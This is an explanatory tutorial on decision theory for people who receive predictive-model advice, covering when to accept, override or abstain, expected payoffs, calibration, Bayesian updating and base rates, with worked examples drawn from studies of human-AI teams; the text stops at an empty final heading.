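# When to accept, override or abstain: optimal policies for decision-makers who receive model advice

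## The decision, the advice and the rewards

A predictive model is a computer program that learns from past cases to answer a question about a new one, such as whether a scan shows disease, a borrower will repay, or a message breaks a forum's rules. In many workplaces, a person receives the model's answer and makes the final decision, sometimes because the law requires it and sometimes because the institution wants to keep people in control. That person can accept the advice, override it with a different answer, or abstain by giving no answer.

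Statistical decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, breaks such a problem into four parts: what the person does not know, what information she has, what she can do, and the reward for each action in each state of the world. Once these are specified, the best action can be calculated. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out these parts for researchers who study human decisions.

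### A reviewer checks a sentence

A reviewer at a company that runs a chatbot reads sentences from the chatbot's replies and records whether each one is accurate. A second model has already checked each sentence, and her screen shows its answer, yes or no, with a confidence figure such as 80%.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied nearly this arrangement at Google DeepMind, with 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot. They ran a fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence, and in each run it searched the web and rated the sentence. They discarded badly formatted runs, took the most common remaining rating as the answer, and used the share of remaining runs that agreed with it as the confidence figure. A displayed confidence of 80% would mean that four in five of the remaining runs gave the same rating, but the answer may not have an 80% chance of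 being right.

The *unknown state* is whether the sentence is accurate. The *advice* is the model's answer and its confidence figure. The reviewer's *own evidence* is everything else she has to go on, such as the wording of the sentence, her knowledge of the subject and her memory of the model's past errors. Hullman and colleagues use one term, the signal, for both the advice and the other evidence. Separating them is useful because the reviewer may know things the model had no access to.

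She has three options:

- **Accept**: she enters the model's answer as the final decision.
- **Override**: she enters her own answer in place of the model's. Her answer may turn out to agree with the model's, but her work has settled the matter and not the advice.
- **Abstain**: she enters no answer and takes a fixed payoff instead.

### What each option earns

A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses β points. Abstaining earns r, whatever the truth about the sentence. The reviewer loses c points for the time and effort of working out her own answer, whether or not it is right. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues) uses the same scheme without the option of abstaining, and fixes the reward at 1 for convenience, since one can rescale other payoffs to fit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a medical example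 of a fixed payoff like r. A physician who orders no biopsy gets the same middling payoff whether or not the patient has the disease, because without the biopsy nobody finds out.

The choice of these numbers matters because it affects whether abstaining is worthwhile. The raters in the Google DeepMind study could select "Can't confidently assess", but Jain and colleagues counted that response as incorrect, which makes r equal to the reward for a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten mainstream tests of language models and found that nine give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a mistake, so a guess on those tests can never score worse than an abstention. They propose stating a penalty in the instructions, for instance 1 point or 9 points off for a wrong answer and 0 for "I don't know".

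The reviewer can't know in advance which payoff she will get. She can compare *expected payoffs*: for each option, multiply every possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. Write p for the probability, on the evidence she holds when she chooses, that the model's answer is right. Write q for the probability that her own answer is or will be right. Then:

- accepting has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)β;
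- overriding has an expected payoff of q − (1 − q)β − c;
- abstaining pays r.

Suppose β = 2, r = 0.1 and c = 0.3. Three sentences with different values of p and q give three different best options.

| Sentence | p | q | Accept | Override | Abstain | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Accept |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 | Override |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.10 | Abstain |

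On sentence A, the reviewer does better to accept the model's answer even though her own would be more likely to be right. The extra five percentage points of accuracy would add 0.15 points to her payoff, but the effort of overriding would subtract 0.3. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly rational person with full information can make this choice. The paper still calls it overreliance, but attributes it to the incentives rather than the person. Whether accepting is a mistake depends on whose payoffs are used. A company that cares only about accuracy would leave out the reviewer's effort, and with c = 0 overriding earns 0.55 on sentence A, against 0.40 for accepting.

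### The chance that this answer is right

Everything in the table depends on p, but the figure people most often have for a model is its average accuracy, which is different from p.

Suppose the fact-checking model was right on 900 of 1,000 past sentences. It reported 60% confidence on 200 of them and was right on 120, or 60%. It was right on 780 of the other 800, or 97.5%. If the model reports 60% confidence on a new sentence, the reviewer has a better estimate of its accuracy in the 60% figure than in the 90% average, which includes the 800 sentences on which the model was much more accurate.

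This is a *conditional probability*, the probability of something given a piece of evidence. In terms of counts, it is how often that thing holds among the cases that share the evidence. More evidence can change it again. Suppose 50 of the 200 low-confidence sentences rely on a news site that the reviewer knows is unreliable, and the model was right on only 15 of those 50. If the new sentence also relies on that site, her p is 0.3. The figures 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 are each correct for different evidence, and the reviewer should use the one based on everything she knows. With the payoffs above, accepting appears to be worth 0.7 points if she uses p = 0.9, but it is worth −1.1 points at p = 0.3.

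The question has only two answers, so if the model's answer has a 30% chance of being right, the opposite answer has a 70% chance. If the reviewer already has an answer and it contradicts the model's, p and q must therefore add up to 1. Before she has worked out her answer, they don't have to, because her answer may turn out to be the same as the model's. The values in the table could therefore sum to more than 1.

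The gap between a model's average accuracy and its chance of being right in a single case is just as visible in real data. Jain and colleagues' model was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. It was right on 60.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, and on about 92% of the rest.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, makes the point in economic terms with a toy bridge. The pylons are the tasks a model can answer correctly, and the planks between them sag more the longer the span. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so an engineer reports an average of 5 metres. Someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span she experiences, weighted by distance, is 6.8 metres. If she tolerates spans of up to 6 metres and can't see the pylons, she is right to stay off the bridge. If she can see them,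 she can use the short spans and avoid the long ones. Real tasks don't lie along a line, but the example illustrates that a person gains from advice she couldn't sensibly follow every time, provided she can tell the good cases from the bad.

A confidence figure is one way of telling them apart, if it has the right relation to the facts. A model has *calibration* when its stated confidence agrees with its frequency of being right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The tutorial *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) uses ten answers at a confidence of 0.7. If seven are right, the model is calibrated at that level, and if only four are right it is not. (Ten answers are too few for a real test. A calibrated model would get four or fewer right about one time in twenty by luck alone.)

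Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds. A model that attaches 90% to every sentence, and is right on 90% of them overall, is perfectly calibrated but gives the reviewer no help with any particular sentence. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) gives the general result that a calibrated prediction that uses no information about the case is the overall average. A calibrated figure on the screen can also differ from the reviewer's p. In the news site example, the 60% was calibrated, but p was 0.3 because she knew something that the figure left out.

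### Who abstains, and who decides

Writers on this subject use "abstain" and "defer" for several arrangements, which differ in who has the last word.

| What happens | Who holds the final decision |
|---|---|
| The person declines to decide and takes r | The person, who leaves the case without an answer |
| The model withholds its answer from the person it advises | The person, now without advice |
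| A system sends some cases to the person and keeps the others | The person on the cases sent, the model on the cases kept |
| The person sends the case to someone else | The other party |

The reviewer's abstention belongs in the first row. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) study the second row in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, where participants make a series of personal finance decisions. In their "AI abstention", the model gives no recommendation on some of the decisions, and the participant must still choose. A model that works alone can also withhold an answer, and the case then has no answer until somebody handles it.

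In the third row, the person never sees the cases that the system keeps. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) calls this arrangement "learning to defer". Its model either makes a prediction or outputs PASS, which leaves the decision to the human. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of such systems, contrasts this arrangement with human oversight, using the example of a forum that must flag harmful messages. With oversight, a moderator sees the model's label on a message and accepts or rejects it. In learning to defer, a software "orchestrator" assigns each message to the model or the moderator, so only one of them judges it.

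The same mathematics covers the fourth row if the other party is about equally good on every case. If the reviewer can pass a sentence to a senior colleague, r is the average value of the colleague's answer minus a penalty for asking. If the colleague is much better on some sentences than on others, r varies by sentence, and the reviewer needs to estimate the colleague's accuracy on each one.

### The idealised decision-maker

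A calculation like the one above finds the best option for an idealised person. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes her as someone who perceives all the information perfectly, works out the probabilities it supports, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. She never tires or overlooks a confidence figure. She takes the effort cost c into account when she considers working out her own answer, but it doesn't limit how well she reads the advice or does the sums.

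In the paper with the biopsy example, Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation of the model's answer has no value to the idealised person if she already has the case and the answer, and a program computes the explanation from them. She could have worked out anything the explanation contains herself. Real people often can't, so an explanation may help them.

The idealised person also knows the rewards, but the stated rewards may not be the ones a real person faces. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker whose evaluators can see whether she relied on AI and mark her down for it. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty for relying on it is equivalent to ten percentage points of accuracy, she will keep her own answer even when she is only 72% sure of it. Her choice is a mistake only when judged by the stated rewards, which leave out the penalty.

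Even the idealised person is often wrong. On 100 sentences like sentence A, accepting every time produces about 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and scores 40 points. Overriding every time produces only about 15 errors, but scores 25 points after the deduction for effort. Accepting is therefore the better policy even though it leads to more errors. On sentence B, a reviewer who accepts has chosen badly, with an expected loss of 0.2 points, even though her answer will be right six times in ten. Hullman and colleagues also distinguish the quality of a decision from its outcome, using the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast. That person has not decided wrongly just because the day stays dry.

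People find it hard to judge others' decisions separately from how they turned out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described medical decisions and gambles to subjects, along with their outcomes, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, but they still rated the same decision more favourably when it had ended well. The first experiment had only 20 subjects, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692, also reports the effect. A manager who goes through a reviewer's wrong answers one at a time can make the same error, and fault the reviewer for accepting advice in some cases where that was the best choice on the evidence she had.

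## When each option is best

The three expected payoffs are easier to compare once p and q each appear only once:

- accepting is worth p(1 + β) − β;
- overriding is worth q(1 + β) − β − c;
- abstaining is worth r.

The factor 1 + β is the gap between a right answer and a wrong one, so it determines how much extra accuracy is worth. Setting two payoffs equal and solving for p or q gives the point at which the better option changes:

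- accepting beats abstaining when p ≥ (β + r)/(1 + β);
- overriding beats abstaining when q ≥ (β + r + c)/(1 + β);
- accepting beats overriding when p ≥ q − c/(1 + β).

When the two sides are exactly equal, the options tie and the reviewer can pick either.

When β = 4, r = 0 and c = 0.2, the reviewer should accept the model's answer rather than abstain if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Because answering herself takes effort, she should give her own answer rather than abstain only if it has at least an 84% chance of being right. She should choose her own answer over the model's only if its chance of being right is more than 4 percentage points higher.

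| p | q | Accept | Override | Abstain | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | Accept |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | Override |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.50 | −0.45 | 0 | Abstain |

At p = 0.82 and q = 0.85, she should accept the model's answer, because she is only 3 percentage points more accurate, which is too little to justify the work. At p = 0.70 and q = 0.75, either answer would be right more often than not, but she should abstain because even her own answer has a one-in-four chance of losing 4 points, which outweighs a three-in-four chance of gaining 1.

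A larger penalty raises the threshold for answering. With r = 0, accepting requires p ≥ 0.5 at β = 1 and p ≥ 0.9 at β = 9. These are two of the three penalties Kalai and colleagues suggest for tests of language models. A larger penalty also makes effort less important. With c = 0.2, the allowance for effort, c/(1 + β), falls from 10 percentage points at β = 1 to 2 at β = 9.

### Accept or solve

Bansal and colleagues study the same choice without the option of abstaining. A person sees the model's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or "solves" the task herself. If a is the probability that she solves it correctly and λ is her effort, she should accept when the model's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). This is the same comparison between accepting and overriding, with a in place of q and λ in place of c.

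In the main experiments, a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the confidence threshold for accepting is 0.75. The person never makes a mistake when she does the work herself, but she should still accept answers with up to a one-in-four chance of being wrong. At 75% confidence, accepting earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, the same as solving, which earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The threshold formula assumes, among other things, that the person is equally accurate on every case. Suppose instead that the reviewer is right on 95% of easy sentences and 65% of hard ones, and half the sentences are of each kind. Her average accuracy is 80%, so with β = 4 and c = 0.2 the formula gives a single threshold of 0.76. The right thresholds are 0.91 for easy sentences and 0.61 for hard ones. If she uses the single threshold, she accepts the model's advice on an easy sentence with p = 0.85 and earns 0.25 points on average,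 when solving would earn 0.55. She also solves a hard sentence with p = 0.70 and loses 0.95 points on average, when accepting would lose 0.50.

People can be more accurate than a model on some problems and less accurate on others. For an experiment on sorting distorted photographs, Holstein and colleagues picked ten images on which people did better than the model, ten on which they did worse, and ten on which they did about equally well. They judged how hard each image was for people by how much six earlier annotators had disagreed about it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) starts with a person whose confidence is the same on every problem, and finds that she should follow the model when its confidence is above a "switch-point". At one extreme, a person who does no better than chance should always follow the model.

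Another premise is that the person can trust the model's confidence. If a model reports 85% confidence on answers that are right only 70% of the time, a reviewer with β = 4 will accept them, expecting to gain an average of 0.25 points per answer, but will actually lose an average of 0.50. Bansal and colleagues warn that their policy can be dangerous in real settings because the person stops thinking whenever the model is confident, and a model with a good record can still fail when conditions change. They also point out that people learn other signs of trouble. Tesla drivers, for example, may learn to take over from Autopilot in sun glare. A person can use such signs to help estimate p.

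The policy depends most on the assumption that a person who solves the task ignores the advice. Bansal and colleagues expect real people to combine the model's answer with their own reasoning. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, 180 participants saw the model's answer and then chose whether to follow it or solve the task themselves. Those who chose to solve it moved to a screen without the advice, which they had already read. Some of them still entered the model's answer, at a rate of 17% with ordinary pay and 45% when every correct independent answer earned a bonus. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since a person and a model that are both usually right will often agree. But several participants wrote that they had chosen to solve the task for the bonus while relying on the model to confirm their answer.

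### After the work is done

Suppose the reviewer has worked out her answer and it contradicts the model's, so p + q = 1. She has already spent the effort and can't get it back, so c no longer affects the choice. With β = 4 and r = 0, she should:

- accept if p ≥ 0.8;
- override if p ≤ 0.2, since q is then at least 0.8;
- abstain if p is between the two.

For other payoffs, the upper limit is (β + r)/(1 + β) and the lower limit is (1 − r)/(1 + β). If she already has strong evidence against the model, the same limits apply before she works out her own answer. At p = 0.1, for example, she can enter the opposite answer without doing that work.

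The p in this rule differs from the p she had before the work, because the disagreement is evidence. In the earlier example, p = 0.82 and q = 0.85, and accepting was the best of the three options. If the model's errors and hers are independent, she can expect the following on 1,000 such sentences:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 697 | 153 |
| Reviewer wrong | 123 | 27 |

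The reviewer and the model agree on 724 sentences, and their shared answer is right on 697 of those, or 96%. They disagree on 276, and the model is right on 123, or 45%. The reviewer should therefore enter the shared answer when they agree and abstain when they don't. Before she works out her own answer, the model's answer has an 82% chance of being right, and she would be right to accept it. If her answer then differs from the model's, that chance falls to 45%.

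*Barriers to AI Adoption* gives a simpler rule for a worker who has an answer and can't abstain. If nobody penalises her for relying on the AI, she should switch to its answer when her own confidence is below its accuracy. In the example, she would keep her answer because 85% is more than 82%. Hers is the likelier of the two answers, but after the disagreement it has only a 55% chance of being right, which is far too low to justify answering when a mistake loses 4 points. The paper also covers employers who reward reliance on AI, which leads the worker to adopt some answers that are less likely to be right than her own.

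A fuller policy uses both the person's confidence and the model's. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) defines a decision policy as a rule that takes these two values and returns an action. It assumes that people's confidence has only a few levels, so a person could in principle learn the best action for each combination by trial and error.

How much a reviewer gains from combining her own evidence with the model's depends on how close the two are in accuracy. *Working with AI* (Lagziel and Tsodikovich, 2024) analyses a person who has her own evidence and then sees the AI's assessment, when one of the two possible answers is more common than the other. Suppose 60% of sentences are accurate, and the reviewer and the model are each right on 80% of them, independently. When they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and she should enter "accurate" because most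 sentences are. By the paper's formula, she will be right 83.2% of the time, compared with 80% if she always follows either the model or her own evidence. Following the model every time becomes her best policy only if it is right on at least about 86% of sentences.

### When checking is worth its cost

Working out an answer gives the decision-maker information. The value of that information is the expected payoff of the best choice she can make after the work, minus the expected payoff of the best choice she could make without it. The work is worth doing if this value is more than c.

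The thresholds at the start of this section assume that the reviewer will enter whatever answer her work produces, so they leave out part of the value of that work. She can gain more if she first compares her answer with the model's and abstains when they differ. For p = 0.82 and q = 0.85, she earns 697 − 4 × 27 = 589 points on 1,000 sentences. Subtracting 200 points for effort leaves 389, or 0.389 per sentence. The next table repeats this calculation for all three pairs, again assuming independent errors.

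| p | q | Best of accept, override and abstain | Do the work, then choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.10 (accept) | 0.389 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.30 (override) | 0.310 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0 (abstain) | 0.025 |

Doing the work and then choosing is best in every row, but this result assumes that the model's and the reviewer's errors are independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. With accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75, both would be wrong on 75 sentences in 1,000 if their errors were independent. If both are wrong on more than about 83, she should abstain without doing the work. With accuracies of 0.82 and 0.85, independent errors would overlap on 27 sentences, and checking remains better than accepting until the overlap reaches about 123.

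A check is worthless if no result would change the decision. Doctors have long used this idea to decide whether to order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains the method, which Pauker and Kassirer introduced. A doctor won't treat a very unlikely disease even after a positive result, and will treat a very likely one even after a negative result. The test is useful only when the probability of disease falls between these extremes, and its cost or risk narrows that range further.

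The range can still be wide. Boyles and colleagues, in a study reviewed by de Rooij and colleagues, gave participants in South Africa hypothetical cases of HIV patients who might also have tuberculosis. The participants' choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient. When a standard molecular test was available, testing made sense at any probability of disease from 8.2% to 97%.

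*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives the same condition for a robot that can ask its user a question before acting. Asking is best only if the answer reduces the expected cost of the decision by more than the cost of the question. Language models don't always follow this condition. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) gave models 74 scenarios in which they could test a collaborator, at a cost, before relying on it. Testing was the better choice in 42 scenarios and skipping the test in 32. In 17 scenarios, neither available test would have reduced later costs, even if it had been free. In another, the test was informative but cost more than it saved. Six of seven models ran it anyway, which raised the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262.

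Advice can also affect how much a person checks. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) studies a person who receives AI advice and then decides what further information to acquire. It shows that advice can lower her expected payoff before information costs are subtracted. Suppose a reviewer without a model works out every answer and is right 90% of the time. With β = 4 and c = 0.2, her payoff is 0.5 before subtracting effort and 0.3 after. She then gets a model that is right 88% of the time and makes all the mistakes she would make, plus a few more. Accepting its answers gives her a payoff of 0.4, so she stops checking. She is better off by 0.1, but her company gets more wrong answers.

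### Two kinds of error

The payoffs so far charge the same β for every mistake. In the reviewer's job, passing a false sentence may be much worse than flagging a true one. Let x be the probability that the sentence is accurate. Let β₁ be the loss from calling a false sentence accurate, and β₂ the loss from calling a true one inaccurate. Then:

- entering "accurate" beats abstaining when x ≥ (β₁ + r)/(1 + β₁);
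- entering "inaccurate" beats abstaining when x ≤ (1 − r)/(1 + β₂).

With β₁ = 9, β₂ = 1 and r = 0, she should enter "accurate" at 0.9 or above, enter "inaccurate" at 0.5 or below, and abstain in between. The threshold for accepting the model's advice therefore depends on its answer, and is p ≥ 0.9 for "accurate" but only p ≥ 0.5 for "inaccurate".

This is a version of Yao's three-way decision model, which Derner applies to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner assigns a penalty of 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction is clear and 2 if it is unsafe. If the instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only if it has more than an 18 in 19 chance (about 95%) of being clear. The robot should refuse below 40% and ask in between. If the instruction is either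 clear or ambiguous, refusing is never best, because asking has a lower penalty in both cases.

The calculation can also be reversed to find the costs that a person's thresholds imply. A reviewer who abstains whenever x is between 0.5 and 0.9, and gets nothing for abstaining, is acting as if β₁ = 9 and β₂ = 1. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) uses this approach to find "equivalent" costs for a classifier when none are given.

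The weights people give to different errors can differ widely from those in a formula. Untreated tuberculosis does far more harm than unnecessary treatment, so the calculated threshold for treating one hard-to-confirm form of the disease is only about a 2% to 3% probability that the patient has it. Most physicians say they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest this may be partly because doctors give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. If the calculation should include that extra weight, the doctors' threshold may be reasonable and the calculated one too low.

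Abstaining is never better than the best answer if its payoff r is at most (1 − β₁β₂)/(2 + β₁ + β₂). This is the value of each answer at the x where the two are equally good, which is where abstaining is most attractive. When both mistakes lose β points, the limit is (1 − β)/2. At β = 4, she should always answer if abstaining loses 1.5 points or more, and at β = 1, if it scores zero or less. The raters in the Google DeepMind study lost as much by abstaining as by being wrong, so they had no reason to abstain, whatever β was.

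*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assumes for a similar reason that the loss from declining to answer is less than half the loss from an error. With more than two possible answers, the most likely one may have less than a 50% chance of being correct, so abstaining can be best even when its loss is more than half that of an error. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to find the answer with the smallest expected loss and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss from abstaining.

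### When a less accurate model serves better

If a person solves every case on which the model is unsure, the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team's score, so a less accurate model can be more useful. Suppose again that a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the person accepts answers with at least 75% confidence. One calibrated model has 95% confidence on 40 of 100 cases and 70% on the other 60, so it is right on 80 cases. The person accepts 40 answers, worth an average of 0.9 points each, and solves the other 60 cases for 0.5 points each, for a total of 66 points. Another calibrated model has 95% confidence on 60 cases and 50% on the other 40. It is right on only 77 cases, but the team scores 74 points because the person can accept 20 more answers.

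Developers usually train models that give advice with log-loss, a penalty that falls in every case as the model puts more probability on the right answer. Bansal and colleagues tried replacing it with a score for the whole team. This score depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer when the person would accept the model's advice, and is constant when she would solve the problem herself.

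The experiments used six datasets with two possible answers per case. Two are artificial sets of 10,000 points each, one of them (Scenario1) built to illustrate the argument. The others cover German loan applicants (1,000 cases), credit risk from the company Fico (9,861), repeat offending (6,172) and deaths in hospital from the MIMIC database (21,139). A linear model and a small neural network were trained on each dataset, first with log-loss and then with the team score, and the results were averaged over 50 splits into training and test data. Training with the team score started from the finished log-loss model, because models that started from random settings were unsure about most cases, and the team score is constant for those cases, so it gave no direction for improvement. No people took part, and the calculations assume that a person who solves a case herself is always right.

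For the linear models, the results with log-loss and the changes after retraining (in brackets) were as follows.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Payoff from actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario1 | 0.858 (−0.165) | 0.524 (+0.102) | 0.593 (+0.061) |
| Moons | 0.885 (−0.020) | 0.687 (+0.079) | 0.790 (−0.006) |
| German credit | 0.754 (−0.015) | 0.529 (0) | 0.594 (−0.019) |
| Fico | 0.729 (−0.247) | 0.487 (+0.013) | 0.575 (−0.075) |
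| Recidivism | 0.669 (−0.170) | 0.485 (+0.015) | 0.520 (−0.020) |
| MIMIC | 0.881 (−0.004) | 0.694 (+0.066) | 0.800 (−0.035) |

On Scenario1, accuracy fell by 0.165 while the expected payoff rose from 0.524 to 0.606 according to the paper's text, though its table implies 0.626. The neural network on the same data is an even clearer example. It began with perfect accuracy but had low confidence on some cases, so the person did unnecessary work on them. After retraining, it was 10 percentage points less accurate, but the payoff from actual outcomes had risen from 0.854 to 0.911.

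The results on real data are much weaker. Across both kinds of model, the payoff from actual outcomes fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons, including all eight on real datasets. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, common in machine learning, between the score used in training and the measure of success. To rule out a failure of the training procedure, they searched exhaustively through linear models with only two features. The expected payoff rose on every dataset, but the payoff from actual outcomes still fell on five of the six. When they searched directly for the model with the best actual payoff, that payoff rose on four datasets, but by no more than 0.007 on any real one.

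The team score probably explains part of the mismatch. When a calibrated model is 80% confident, accepting its answer earns 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 points on average, more than the 0.5 from solving. The training score gives 0.6 when the answer is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. By this score, accepting scores higher than solving only when the model's confidence is above about 85%, although the person gains from accepting above 75%.

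After retraining, the linear models for the Fico and recidivism datasets were unsure about every case, so the person solved everything and earned 0.5. The original Fico model had earned 0.575, so retraining removed its advantage over the person working alone. The actual outcomes are therefore evidence against the interpretation of Bansal and colleagues, who take the original models' low expected payoffs as a sign that some tasks may be better done without AI advice.

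They also varied the person's accuracy and the cost of mistakes. When the person is right 80% of the time, the threshold for accepting falls to 0.55, and the expected gain from retraining on Fico rises from 0.013 to 0.133. When the cost of a mistake rises from 1 to 5, the threshold rises to about 0.92, and the gain disappears on MIMIC but grows from 0 to 0.118 on the German credit data.

Lagziel and Tsodikovich find that a less accurate model can also help for a reason unrelated to effort. Their decision-maker would rather be wrong with the model than wrong alone, because she can share the blame. In the earlier example, 60% of sentences are accurate and the reviewer is right on 80%. Suppose she gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a mistake she shares with the model, and loses 3 for a mistake made against its advice. By their formulas, she uses both her own judgment and the model's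 advice as long as the model is right on less than 75% of sentences. Just below that threshold, her final answers are right 81% of the time. Above it, she protects herself by always following the model, and her accuracy drops to 75%. It returns to 81% only when the model's own accuracy reaches 81%.

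## How likely the model is to be right in this case

The thresholds for accepting, overriding and abstaining are no better than the reviewer's estimate of p. She can estimate p by using Bayes' rule to combine the model's past record, its confidence on this sentence and her own evidence.

The rule is simplest in *odds*, the probability that an answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. A 90% chance of being right is odds of 9 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the chance of seeing that evidence if the answer is right divided by the chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong.

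### Agreement and disagreement

Suppose the model is right on 90% of sentences and the reviewer on 80%. Half the sentences are accurate, each is as reliable on accurate sentences as on inaccurate ones, and their errors are independent. The reviewer will agree with the model 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so the likelihood ratio for the model being right is 4 if she agrees and 1/4 if she disagrees.

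- If they agree, the odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, and the shared answer is right with probability 0.973.
- If they disagree, the odds are 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 to 1, and the model is right with probability 0.692.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 sentences, they agree on 740, and the shared answer is right on 720 of those. They disagree on the other 260, and the model is right on 180 of those.

If r = 0, the model has a 0.692 probability of being right when the reviewer disagrees with it. She should accept its answer if β = 1, because 0.692 is above 0.5, and abstain if β = 4, because 0.692 is between 0.2 and 0.8.

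The penalty also changes how much her own answer adds to her score. At β = 1, she enters the model's answer whether or not she agrees with it, so she scores 0.8 points per sentence, the same as if she hadn't read any of them. At β = 4, she would score 0.5 by always accepting the model's answer, and 0.64 by entering it only when she agrees and abstaining otherwise. Her own answer then adds 0.14 points per sentence, before subtracting effort, even though she is less accurate than the model.

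If the model's confidence is calibrated, she should use its confidence on this sentence instead of the 90% average. When they disagree, p is 0.89 if the model's confidence is 97% and 0.27 if it is 60%. With β = 4, she should accept an answer she disagrees with only if the model's confidence is at least 94%. This calculation assumes that she is right on 80% of sentences whatever the model's confidence, which is doubtful because sentences that are hard for the model may also be hard for her.

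In the earlier example, she was right on 95% of easy sentences and 65% of hard ones. If the model is right on 90% of both, p after a disagreement is 0.32 on an easy sentence and 0.83 on a hard one. With β = 4, she should abstain on the easy sentence and accept on the hard one. If she had used her 80% average instead, she would have abstained on both.

Sometimes an institution combines a person's answer with the model's probabilities without knowing how sure she was. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) gives a method for this case, which first calibrates the model's confidence. It then multiplies the model's probability for each possible answer by how often the person gives her current label in cases where that answer is correct, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Those frequencies come from her *confusion matrix*, which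 records how often she gives each label for each true answer.

Suppose the model gives a sentence a 60% chance of being accurate, and the reviewer marks 90% of accurate sentences "accurate" and 70% of inaccurate ones "inaccurate". The chance rises to 82% if she marks the sentence "accurate" and falls to 18% if she marks it "inaccurate". Her "inaccurate" is stronger evidence than her "accurate", with a likelihood ratio of 7 rather than 3, but this difference isn't visible in her average accuracy of 80%.

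The method still loses some of what the reviewer knows. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the combined probability generally isn't calibrated within the groups of cases she can tell apart, because a single label doesn't show which group she put the case in. A reviewer who combines the evidence herself avoids this problem, provided she can judge how strong her own evidence is.

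### When one answer is rare

The model has a 0.692 chance of being right in each disagreement only because half the sentences are accurate. If 95% were accurate and nothing else changed, the model would still be right in 180 of 260 disagreements, but its chance of being right in any one of them would depend heavily on whether it had labelled the sentence accurate or inaccurate.

| Model's answer | Reviewer's answer | Model right | Model wrong | p |
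|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Inaccurate | 171 | 4 | 0.977 |
| Inaccurate | Accurate | 9 | 76 | 0.106 |

With β = 4, the reviewer should enter "accurate" in both rows. In the second row that means overriding a model that is right on 90% of sentences.

A well-known mistake is to ignore the *base rate*, which is how common each answer is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. The test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, but only 1% of the women have cancer, so a woman who tests positive has about a 7% chance of having it. Physicians often estimate that chance at 80%.

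A calibrated confidence figure already includes the base rate, and adding it again would count it twice. But the figure includes the base rate of the data the model learned from, which may not be the one that applies now. Von Felten and colleagues describe a screening tool trained on patients from an outbreak of dengue fever, which may overdiagnose dengue once the outbreak is over. Suppose half the patients in its data had dengue, and it now reports an 80% chance in a place where 1 patient in 100 has it. The odds of 4 to 1 need to be multiplied by 1/99, which brings the chance down to about 4%. (This correction works only if the disease produces the same symptoms in both places.)

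### An accuracy that is still uncertain

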